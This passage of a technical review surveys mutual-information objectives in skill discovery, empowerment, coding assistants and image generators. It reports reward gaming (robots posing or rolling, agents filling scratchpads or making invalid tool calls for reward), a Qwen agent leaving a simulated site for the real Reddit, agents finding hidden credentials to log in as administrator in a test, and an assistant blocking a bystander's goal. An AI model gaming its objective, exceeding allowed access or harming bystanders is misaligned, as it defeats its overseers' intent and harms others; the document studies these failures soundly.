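‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

With a skill vector of length 1, an ant that can move between any two of its poses in 10 steps can earn a total reward of at most 10 by posing, while an ant that walks steadily for a 200-step episode can earn up to 200.

METRA was the first method of this kind to learn varied locomotion from images on a simulated quadruped and a humanoid. None of the 11 earlier methods in the comparison did so. The images were 64 by 64 pixels, and the researchers coloured the floor so that the agent could infer its location from them. The robot received no reward for the colours, but if its position had not been visible, no distance measure could have favoured travel.

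Counting time steps has its own weaknesses. It doesn't distinguish between ways of covering ground, so METRA's half-cheetah often rolls instead of running. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* reports that it flipped over in more than 70% of episodes when it learned from images. The METRA researchers also point out a problem with changes that are hard to undo. Distance in φ is the same in both directions, so it can't exceed the number of steps in the quicker direction. Knocking a cup off a table takes a moment and putting it back may be impossible, but METRA can place the two states no further apart than the time the knock takes.

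### Distance between descriptions

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (LGSD; Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to define the distance between states. A fixed program first turns the robot's state into a sentence. GPT-4 Turbo then writes a description of the state according to a prompt, and a second model turns the description into a vector. The distance between two states is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so it is zero whenever the descriptions match. The constraint on φ uses this distance between consecutive states, and the reward has the same form as in LSD.

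In a test of LGSD, a robot arm started as far from a cube as the set-up allowed. Across 200 random skills, the arm moved the cube 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as with the next-best method. LSD, CSD and METRA moved the cube somewhat, while DIAYN and DADS did not move it.

But the prompt contributed a great deal to this result. It was written so that the language model would describe only the distance between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and then how far the cube had travelled. A robotics engineer writing a reward by hand for pushing a cube would probably choose the same two stages. The other methods received the full state and no such hint, so the fivefold difference reflects both the hint and the language model. In another test, prompts confined an ant to the northern, southern, eastern or western half of a plane. This control is useful, but it also comes from the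 person writing the prompt.

Descriptions can also differ when the states they describe are nearly identical. If the model changes its wording when a number crosses a rounding threshold, the distance is positive, and a robot could earn reward for an unimportant movement. Rho, Li and colleagues set the model's randomness to zero, which makes the same state produce the same description, but nearly identical states can still produce different ones.

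### Whether mutual information was to blame

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA's gains can largely be explained within mutual information skill learning (MISL), even though METRA's success had seemed to show that skill discovery had to abandon mutual information. Eysenbach, who led the work on DIAYN, is a co-author.

METRA's theory limits the change in φ at every step, but its code enforces the limit with a single multiplier, which controls only the average of ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖². After long training on the ant, this average was 0.9884 over 10,000 transitions, close to the limit of 1, with individual values both above and below 1.

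Next, they compared METRA's training of φ with a contrastive lower bound on mutual information. Write δ for the one-step change φ(s′) − φ(s), and z̃ for a random skill. The bound is

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[δᵀz] − E[log E exp(δᵀz̃)]

The first term rewards a step for matching its own skill, and the second penalizes it for matching random skills. METRA has the same first term but limits the step's length instead of using the second. The two methods are nearly the same because the second term is approximately a penalty on squared length. If z̃ has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction in d dimensions, then δᵀz̃ averages to zero and its square averages to ‖δ‖²/d. For small δ, the logarithm is therefore about ‖δ‖²/2d. The approximation is still good when δ has length 1. In two dimensions, it gives 0.25, and the exact value is 0.236. When Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's loss for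 φ with the contrastive bound, the ant covered as much ground as before.

METRA rewards the policy with δᵀz alone, whereas a mutual information reward would also subtract the second term. Zheng and colleagues call this an "anti-exploration term" because it discourages long steps in φ. They interpret METRA's reward as a lower bound on an information bottleneck, I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;δ), though their proof relies on several approximations.

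Their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains φ on the contrastive bound with the second term multiplied by 5, and rewards the policy with δᵀz. It also predicts the robot's future change in φ as a vector instead of a single total reward. CSF doesn't use METRA's adjustable multiplier and has fewer settings to tune overall.

Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks, with ten runs each. CSF covered about as much as METRA on four of them, considerably more on a robot arm task called Robobin, and less on the quadruped. When the robots had to reach goals and stay there, CSF did better on the ant and somewhat worse on the quadruped, the humanoid and the kitchen. Overall, the two methods performed roughly equally.

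Putting the anti-exploration term back into the policy's reward made CSF maximize the mutual information bound itself, and it then failed to discover skills. Replacing the inner product δᵀz with other ways of scoring a match, such as an ordinary network that takes both states as input, was also "catastrophic for performance".

The paper therefore makes a good case that φ can be trained by maximizing mutual information, and that METRA's results don't need the Wasserstein theory. It does not show that mutual information is a good reward for the policy. The anti-exploration term is approximately a penalty on squared length, and so is the norm term that Park and colleagues deleted to obtain LSD. CSF and LSD each work after dropping the part of the bound that makes extra distance worthless. CSF also retains a measure of distance, because its penalty limits the typical change in φ per time step.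 As in METRA, a robot can build up a large total change in φ only by moving in a consistent direction over many steps.

### Reference motions and foundation models

All of these distances become less reliable guides to useful behaviour as a body gains joints. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, trained METRA on a humanoid with 69 action dimensions and 359 observation dimensions. The humanoid's arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and more or less at random. Such a body can take an enormous number of configurations, and very few of them belong to anything a person would call a skill.

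Their method, RGSD, starts with 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the robot moves at all, an encoder learns to map every state from one recording to the same direction on a sphere, and different recordings to different directions. The researchers then freeze the encoder and use it as the decoder in DIAYN's reward, which becomes

r = constant + κ μ(s)ᵀz

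where μ(s) is the encoder's direction for state s and κ is a fixed number. If z is the direction for a recorded run, the reward is highest when the robot's state resembles that run. If z lies between recordings, the robot looks for something new. During this search a copy of the encoder can adapt, but a KL penalty keeps it close to the original.

RGSD returns to a mutual information reward and does not reward distance. Its decoder is frozen and already associates each direction with a human movement, so it cannot adapt to whatever poses the robot adopts. The robot learned to imitate the recorded movements and also produced variations on them. The recordings define what counts as a skill, so the method has no obvious way to find useful behaviour unrelated to them.

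*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* introduces FoG, which multiplies METRA's reward by a score f(s′) that is 1 for desirable states and usually 0 for undesirable ones. For robots that observe their state as numbers, ChatGPT or Claude writes the scoring function. To prevent the half-cheetah from flipping, the generated function used a threshold of 1.57 radians, or 90 degrees, on the angle of the body. For robots that learn from images, CLIP, a model that matches images to text, checks whether the image is closer to "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over".

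FoG flipped less often than METRA while covering about as much ground. DoDont, an earlier method that learns its scores from demonstrations, flipped in more than 35% of episodes. Its classifier had used the colour of the ground to tell normal postures from flipped ones, so it gave high scores to unseen undesirable behaviour. This is the same kind of failure as the posing ant, but it occurred in the component meant to supply human preferences.

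The multiplication may also open a new loophole. In METRA, moving back towards the start loses as much reward as moving away gained. If rolling scores 0, a half-cheetah could in principle gain reward by running forward upright, roll back without losing any, and repeat.

FoG also trained robots to avoid hazardous areas marked by floor colour. A hand-written score did better than FoG on this task, because a boundary on the floor is easy to specify, but did poorly at preventing flips, where a good score is harder to write. Foundation models are therefore most useful for preferences that people can describe more easily than they can program.

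## Empowerment: rewarding an agent for control over its future

Skill discovery rewards an agent when its behaviour reveals a randomly drawn code. Empowerment is a related, older objective that uses no code. It measures how far an agent's actions could determine what happens next, and an agent that maximizes it looks for situations with many options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and their *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) describes it as quantifying the options "available and visible to the organism". *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

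Formally, the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | S = s)

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the state that follows them, or whatever part of it the agent can sense. Empowerment is a channel capacity, the most information that can be sent through a channel by choosing its inputs well, where the actions are the inputs and the environment is the channel. Because it is a maximum, empowerment describes what the agent could do from a state, not what it does. For example, a person sitting still in an unlocked room has far more empowerment than a person pacing a locked one.

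In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so H(S′|A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S′). This entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by picking one action sequence for each state and choosing among them with equal probability. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

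With noise, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from an even mix of action sequences and repeatedly shifts probability towards those with distinctive outcomes. It has to consider every sequence, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) calls it too expensive to run on a working robot. The method that Mohamed and Rezende published in 2015 uses the variational bound instead, and training also adjusts how the agent draws its actions. For a single action, Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the resulting reward as

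r = log q(a|s,s′) − log π(a|s)

where q is the decoder and π is the agent's policy. The average of this reward never exceeds the empowerment.

### A grid and a scratchpad

Suppose an agent on a large open grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay still. In four steps it can choose among 5⁴ = 625 action sequences, but many end in the same cell. For example, north then east leads to the same cell as east then north. The agent can reach the 41 cells that are at most four moves away, so its empowerment is log₂ 41 = 5.36 bits.

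Now suppose the agent can sit at a desk, where each of the five actions writes a different symbol on a scratchpad instead of moving the agent. The order of the symbols stays visible, so all 625 four-step sequences leave different results and the empowerment is 9.29 bits, the maximum possible with five actions and four steps. An agent that maximizes four-step empowerment would therefore sit and write meaningless symbols instead of moving around.

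Looking further ahead makes the preference stronger. The number of cells within reach grows with the square of the number of steps, while the number of possible strings multiplies by five at each step:

| Steps | Reachable cells | Empowerment on the grid (bits) | Empowerment at the scratchpad (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 41 | 5.36 | 9.29 |
| 10 | 221 | 7.79 | 23.2 |
| 20 | 841 | 9.72 | 46.4 |

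*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a similar result for a robot that tries to empower a person. The person has four possible goals, and the robot can offer one of two interfaces. The first lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals, but blocks the goals themselves. The second freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they want.

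At each of three steps, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing. These eight choices make 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The useful interface allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore offers the useless switches. Adding more switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

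A designer can prevent this by changing what counts as the outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the state the agent seeks to control. With a sensor that reads only position, empowerment is 0 bits at the desk and still 5.36 bits in the open grid. But this sensor is the x-y prior again, and the designer still has to know which parts of the state matter.

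### Noise, displays and the present state

Empowerment does avoid one well-known trap. Written from the side of the outcome, the mutual information is

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′|s) − H(S′|A,s)

Suppose a television shows one of 1,024 pictures at random. This adds 10 bits to the first term, because the next state becomes less certain, and 10 bits to the second, because knowing the action does not help predict the picture. The two cancel, so the television contributes nothing. If the agent has a remote control that selects any of the pictures, the picture still adds 10 bits to the first term but nothing to the second, so the agent gains 10 bits with a single press.

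Belikov also contrasts agents rewarded for prediction errors, which can get stuck watching a source of noise, with agents rewarded for empowerment, which can get stuck flipping a switch with many settings. Two agents can also act as switches for each other. If one sends arbitrary messages and the other answers each with a different fixed reply, the sender controls what it will hear next and earns a reward equal to the logarithm of the number of messages, though neither has communicated anything useful.

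Belikov doubts that a better objective can solve this problem and suggests changing the environment instead. If every action used energy, and low energy made the motors unreliable, an agent would eventually have to leave its switch to recharge. But under the same objective it could then go straight back, unless other agents had taken the switch or the world had changed.

Conditioning on the present state s also matters. An agent might always press a left-hand button in one room and a right-hand button in another, where neither button does anything. It spends half its time in each room and rarely changes rooms. Anyone who sees which button it pressed can tell which room it is in and predict where it will be next. The unconditional mutual information I(A;S′) is therefore almost 1 bit, although the agent has no influence. Once the present room is known, the action is certain and carries no information,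 so I(A;S′|s) is zero.

The error comes from using actions that already depend on the state. Klyubin and colleagues' definition avoids it by treating the actions as interventions, chosen without regard to what the agent would normally do. Salge and colleagues explain that, under this definition, ignoring the present state can only lower the calculated empowerment. Suppose an agent senses only a lamp, and the lamp's switch works in opposite directions in two rooms, so that up means on in one and off in the other. In either room the agent controls the lamp completely and has 1 bit of empowerment. If the calculation ignores which room the agent is in, and the rooms are equally likely, both switch positions leave the lamp on half the time and the calculated empowerment is 0 bits.

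Conditioning on the start of a sequence is not always enough, because an agent can react to later events. In an example from Belikov, a dealer turns over k random cards and stacks them on a table, and a robot waves left for red and right for black. Every wave can be inferred from the final stack, so the actions and the final state share k bits, even though the robot only copied what it saw. Belikov's alternative objective measures the uncertainty of each action given everything the robot has seen up to that moment, so copying scores zero. But if the robot has a notebook, it gets the highest score by filling it with random symbols, which is the scratchpad problem again.

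### When all goals are equally likely

The usual argument for empowerment is that having options is useful when nobody knows what the agent will need to do. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a measure of preparedness, but they acknowledge that an agent that maximizes it will not seek out a goal state that offers few options.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, set out a formal version, which they adapt from a 2024 paper by Myers and colleagues. It concerns effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows, without the maximum. The argument makes three assumptions. Rewards are spread uniformly over the states of the world, every state is reachable, and the agent is more likely to choose actions that bring more reward. In the limit of a very long horizon,

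√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions, e is 2.718, and J is the expected reward, averaged over goals and including a bonus for acting randomly. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a high J.

In the scratchpad example, the agent's best choice depends on the assumption about rewards. If the 41 cells and 625 strings are all equally likely to be the goal, an agent at the desk can achieve 94% of the goals and an agent on the grid only 6%, so the desk is the right choice. But if a person is more likely to want the agent in some cell than to want some string, the grid is better, and if nobody wants strings, the desk is worthless. The assumption gives strings 94% of the weight only because there are so many of them. The weights also depend on how someone describes the world, since adding ten irrelevant on/off lamps to the description multiplies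 the number of states by 1,024.

Even without irrelevant states, empowerment is an imperfect measure of how well a person can attain their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with how reliably a person could attain the goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

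### Measuring the empowerment of language model agents

Song and colleagues use effective empowerment to test agents' ability without a list of tasks with known answers. Since the measure does not take a maximum over possible ways of acting, the result depends on how well the agent uses its options as well as on how many it has. An agent that took the same action whenever it reached a given state would score zero, however capable it was, so the researchers prompt each agent with many goals to vary its behaviour. The goals do not enter the calculation.

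Their estimator, EELMA, has to cope with the fact that text can describe one state in many ways. Simply counting sentences would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different places. EELMA first turns each observation o and action a into a vector. Networks φ and ψ then learn to pick out the true future observation o* from a set that also includes futures from other runs. They do this once with the action and once without it, and the estimate is the average difference between the two scores:

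φ(o,a)·ψ(o*) − φ(o)·ψ(o*)

If knowing the action makes the future easier to pick out, the difference is positive. On a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values. With paraphrased descriptions of the grid, EELMA's typical error was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 for counting. Removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid, and the agents' rewards fell too.

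The results were more mixed on realistic tasks. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Effective empowerment had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward on three of the four sites, but no clear relationship on the shopping site, where the agents also had to reason about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, which could easily arise by chance with so few points. Simple measures of how much the agent's behaviour varied had correlations of at most 0.16.

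Two of the exceptions resemble the scratchpad. Qwen did badly on the simulated Reddit site but had fairly high effective empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. On the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, smaller models had higher effective empowerment than larger ones. They invented many different invalid tool calls, each with its own error message. The call predicted the message, so the mutual information was high, though the agents completed only 3–7% of the tasks. These agents weren't trained to maximize empowerment, but if they were, invalid calls would be an easy way to earn reward.

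The measure may be more useful for detecting moments when an agent gains access to something. Song and colleagues altered the shopping site's administration page so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (Mutual information cannot be negative, but this approximation of it can.)

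### Training an assistant to empower its user

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. Such assistants often write too much, and the user then has to find and fix the part that rests on a wrong guess. The researchers' method, Empower, trains the assistant to write only what the user would predictably have written anyway. It builds the training data as follows:

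1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each possible length of the true continuation is, given the text before the cut.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose surprise, −log₂ of its probability, stays below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation and then stop.

The link to empowerment is an upper bound. Write X for the next token (a word or part of a word) that the user would type, and F for the future text. Given the text so far,

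I(X;F) = H(X) − H(X|F) ≤ H(X)

Predictable text has low entropy, so the user has little effective empowerment while typing it. If the assistant fills it in, the user can move on to choices that matter more.

The bound shows that a predictable token carries little information about the future, but not that an unpredictable token has important consequences. Suppose a programmer is about to name a variable and is equally likely to choose any of four names. H(X) is 2 bits, so the choice counts as empowering, although the program will do the same thing whichever name it uses. A tighter estimate wouldn't help if later lines use the variable, because those lines reveal the name and the true mutual information with the future text is also 2 bits. It would be zero only if F were the program's behaviour instead of its text. The bound itself is loose for the wording of a comment that nothing later refers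 to, because H(X) is high and I(X;F) is close to zero.

The opposite error could do more harm. If 95% of programs use "less than or equal to" at some point, that choice has a surprise of only 0.07 bits, so the assistant will tend to fill it in, even though it may be the most important decision in the program for the other 5% of users.

Neither problem makes the method useless. When the assistant stops at a variable name, the user only has to type a few more characters. The assistant's ability to exploit the objective is also limited by its training data, because it learns to reproduce parts of existing programs and earns no reward for creating pointless choices.

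Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on attempts at 4,138 competitive programming problems. Gemma-3-27B wrote these attempts and also simulated the user in the tests, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding its own code. On 554 new problems, Empower led to more correct programs than any baseline, including assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the success rate was more than double that of the strongest baseline. For these tests η was 0.32 bits, so the assistant learned only from continuations with a probability above 80%.

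The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, using a looser threshold of 4 bits (a probability of about 6%). The baseline was an untrained Llama assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
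| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, though the difference in relevance was not. But Empower's suggestions were about half as long and much less frequent, so participants may have liked it mainly because it interrupted them less. The study did not include an assistant trained to make equally short suggestions without the probability threshold. The simulated tests did compare Empower with assistants that made short suggestions, so they are better evidence that choosing where to stop matters.

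### Effects on bystanders

An assistant that maximizes one person's options can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 5-by-5 grids with movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. They trained the assistant either to maximize the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted a layout as disempowering if the trained assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant that acted at random.

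| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an empowerment-maximizing assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user had no reason to go there.

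Maximizing empowerment did less harm than inferring goals, especially when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random. They also tried maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, this joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly, and the researchers see no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each person.

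## Image generators with a controllable code: InfoGAN

Robots and agents trained only to be distinguishable can learn useless differences. An image generator can also be trained to make its pictures look real, which rules out some of these differences. InfoGAN combines both objectives, and its codes often came to control something obvious, such as the slant of a handwritten digit.

InfoGAN extends the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an image. A discriminator receives real and generated images and estimates the probability D that each one is real. (Robotics papers use "discriminator" for the decoder, but a GAN's discriminator only judges realism.) Both networks train on the same quantity:

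V = E[log D(real image)] + E[log(1 − D(generated image))]

Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it. With the best possible discriminator, V reaches its minimum of −2 ln 2 (about −1.39 nats) only when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, in which case D is ½ everywhere.

In an ordinary GAN, nobody decides what each input number does. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the input into noise z and a small code c, and added a decoder that tries to recover c from the finished image x. The generator and decoder minimize

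V − λ × (H(c) + E[log q(c|x)])

The bracket is the variational lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the image, and λ sets its weight.

### What the codes came to control

For handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues gave the generator a ten-way code, two continuous codes between −1 and 1, and 62 noise variables. The bound for the ten-way code quickly rose to about its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The researchers also trained an ordinary GAN with a decoder attached, but did not reward the generator for revealing the code. This GAN's images carried little information about the code, though the researchers caution that a different network might have used it more.

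Each value of the ten-way code mostly produced one type of digit. When the researchers matched each value to a digit and used the code to classify images, the error rate was 5%, although training had used no labels. One continuous code controlled rotation and the other controlled width. Both kept working when the researchers varied them from −2 to 2, which extends well beyond the training range.

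On computer-rendered faces, the codes controlled pose, elevation, lighting and width. On photographs of celebrities, they controlled pose, glasses, hairstyle and emotion.

The results for faces and rendered chairs, however, involved a good deal of human selection. For each factor, the published pictures show whichever of five runs looked most like earlier results from supervised methods, and most factors had their own training settings. The chair generator's single continuous code controlled rotation when its information term had a weight of 10, and width when the weight was 0.05 and some other settings differed. The bound has no term for rotation or width, so the settings and the choice of run helped determine what the code meant.

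### Why the code was not a faint pixel pattern

A generator could also reveal a ten-way code by setting one corner pixel to one of ten nearly identical shades of grey. The realism loss discourages this because real digit images have black corners, so the discriminator would learn to detect grey corners and V would rise.

But the realism loss does not rule out patterns that real images already contain. Suppose someone counts the bright pixels in each real digit image and sorts the images by the last digit of the count. The ten groups should be about equally common. A generator that draws a realistic image from group 7 whenever the code is 7 reproduces the real distribution, and the code is fully recoverable. Its total loss, with λ at 1, is −1.39 − 2.30 = −3.69 nats, the same as for a generator whose code controls the type of digit. Any other rule that divides the real images into ten equally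 common groups does just as well. (Chen and colleagues themselves mention whether the number of red pixels is odd or even as an example of a feature nobody would want.)

Images have plenty of room for such codes. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that most of the information in an image is fine perceptual detail, which is largely the same across image classes.

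The architecture of the networks probably explains much of InfoGAN's success. A convolutional network can recognise a 7 more easily than it can compute the last digit of a pixel count, and the generator can also control the shape more easily. In most of the experiments, the decoder shared its convolutional layers with the discriminator, so it may have favoured features that matter for realism. Both explanations are conjectures. Chen and colleagues describe the shared layers as a way to save computation and do not compare them with a separate decoder.

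The choice of code distribution probably also helped. A ten-way code with equal probabilities suits a dataset with ten roughly equally common digits, and the researchers chose it for that reason. They report no digit experiments with seven or fifteen values. On the celebrity photographs, which have no natural division into ten, one ten-way code divided the angle of the face into steps, and only some values of another corresponded to glasses.

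*InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (Lin, Thekumparampil et al., 2019) tested some of the possible causes on simple shapes that vary in five ways, including size and rotation. It measured how well each code controls a single factor, on a scale from 0.2 to 1. An existing version of InfoGAN scored 0.59, and techniques for stabilising GAN training raised this to 0.83. The adversarial half of the method therefore matters a lot, though the changes may also have affected the layers that the decoder shares with the discriminator.

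InfoGAN's decoder assumes that the continuous codes are independent given the image. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) argues that this assumption favours codes that control separate factors. When Lin and colleagues allowed the decoder's errors to be correlated, the score fell to 0.2 and training broke down. This fits the argument, but the breakdown alone could explain the low score. The assumption also stops favouring any particular arrangement of the codes once the image reveals them exactly, because the decoder then has no errors to be correlated.

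### Why images alone cannot settle the meaning

The pixel-count example concerns a discrete code. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result for continuous ones. Suppose that the slant s and width w of a digit are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution. Define two new numbers:

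u = (s + w)/√2 and v = (s − w)/√2

These are also independent and standard normal, but changing u alone changes both the slant and the width. A generator that receives u and v can apply the same two formulas to recover s and w, then draw the same images as the original generator. The two generators produce the same distribution of images, so images alone cannot determine whether a method should learn s and w or u and v.

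The theorem covers two or more independent continuous factors, including the uniform codes that InfoGAN uses, and shows that there are infinitely many ways to mix them completely. Each mixture is invertible, so it also leaves the mutual information between code and image unchanged. InfoGAN's two loss terms therefore cannot distinguish a meaningful code from a mixed one. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the networks and the data have to supply the preference that the objective lacks, and they leave open that meaningful factors can be learned in practice.

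They then trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, six strengths of each method's extra loss term, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code and rebuilds it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about InfoGAN. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores for separating the factors. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

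A user without labels also had no reliable way to find the good runs. Reconstruction error and similar measures showed no clear relationship with the scores. Locatello and colleagues tried choosing settings on one dataset with labels and applying them to another. When they used the same score on both datasets, the chosen settings did at least as well as a random choice 59.3% of the time. This fell to 54.9% when they used a different score on the second dataset.

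Lin and colleagues offer a partial answer. They assume that good models resemble each other more than bad ones do, so they train many and keep the one most similar to the rest. This method selected better models than tuning with labels had. The result is compatible with the theorem, because similar networks trained on the same images can share a bias that does not come from the objective. If that bias favored a mixed code, the method would select a model with a mixed code.

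### Posterior collapse: when the generator ignores the code

A variational autoencoder (VAE) can fail in the opposite way, with a code that means nothing at all. Its encoder turns an image x into a distribution q(z|x) over codes, and its generator rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. (Most papers call this generator the decoder.) Training maximizes

E[log p(x|z)] − E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))]

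The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes codes that depart from a fixed distribution p(z). Averaged over images, this penalty equals

I(X;Z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over all images together. The VAE therefore pays one nat for every nat of information that the code carries.

Suppose the code specifies the type of digit. If the generator can already model the full distribution of digit images without a code, knowing the type raises the average log probability of an image by 2.30 nats. The penalty is at least 2.30 nats, so using the code brings no net gain. A weaker generator, which cannot model all ten types at once, would gain more than 2.30 nats from the code and keep using it.

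Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) show in *InfoVAE* that ignoring the code is a global optimum when the generator is flexible enough. They tested a VAE on handwritten digits with PixelCNN, a powerful generator that predicts each pixel from earlier ones. A classifier trying to recognise digits from the codes did no better than random guessing. Too much noise in the generator can also make a VAE ignore its code, a failure called posterior collapse. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) derives that a VAE whose generator adds Gaussian noise collapses when the noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the variance of the images in the direction where they differ most, so above it the model can treat all the differences between images as noise.

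InfoVAE adds α × I(X;Z) to the objective and multiplies the penalty on the overall distribution of codes by a weight λ. The result is

E[log p(x|z)] − (1 − α) E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] − (α + λ − 1) KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

With α = 1, the middle term disappears. The distribution of codes across all images must still match p(z), but the encoder can make the code for a single image arbitrarily specific. Encoding the type of digit now gains 2.30 nats with no penalty, so the objective favors a generator that uses the code.

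Encoding the code in the last digit of the pixel count would also gain 2.30 nats without any penalty. For a continuous code with a standard normal p(z), replacing s and w with u and v leaves all three terms unchanged. The information term therefore rewards using the code but doesn't favour any particular meaning for it.

*InfoDiffusion* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements that agree with this. On images of simple 3D scenes, they scored how far each number in the code predicted just one attribute (1 is perfect). A plain VAE scored 0.276 and InfoVAE only 0.134. Their own method adds an information term to a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. With the weight on information held fixed, it scored 0.109 or 0.342, depending on the weight of the term that keeps the codes close to p(z). Wang and colleagues nevertheless credit the information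 term with separating attributes. On celebrity photographs, their code captured about three attributes, compared with two for a diffusion autoencoder without the term.

### Information terms in current generators

Recent image generators still use versions of InfoGAN's objective. In *CoFi-UCGen*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a GAN a code made of bits and train an encoder to recover the code from the generated image with a small squared error. They show that this maximizes a bound on mutual information. A diffusion model then adds fine detail. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) trains a diffusion model to carry information about "slots", vectors that should each represent one object, by comparing matched and mismatched slots.

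A diffusion model can use its code without an explicit information term. *On Designing Diffusion Autoencoders for Efficient Generation and Representation Learning* (2025) found measurable mutual information between code and image throughout denoising, even though the model could in principle have relied on the partly denoised image instead.

Text-to-image generators largely avoid the problem of learning a code with no clear meaning, because people supply the captions. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* shows that classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the effect of a caption or class label, increases the mutual information between that label and the image. Because the label already has a meaning, the model is less likely to achieve this increase through an arbitrary code.

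*Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a code without labels can be conveyed by a very faint pattern. In one example, a code is −1 or +1 with equal probability and shifts one coordinate of the output by *a* times the code, which conveys 1 bit however small *a* is. The paper's method adds noise to the output before measuring the information. The code then conveys only 0.007 bits when *a* is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, 0.49 bits when the two are equal, and 0.99 bits when *a* is three times as large. Such noise would erase the last digit of a pixel count, but not a large but pointless difference, such as ten clearly distinct background colours in a dataset where backgrounds vary. Somebody also still has to choose how much noise to add.

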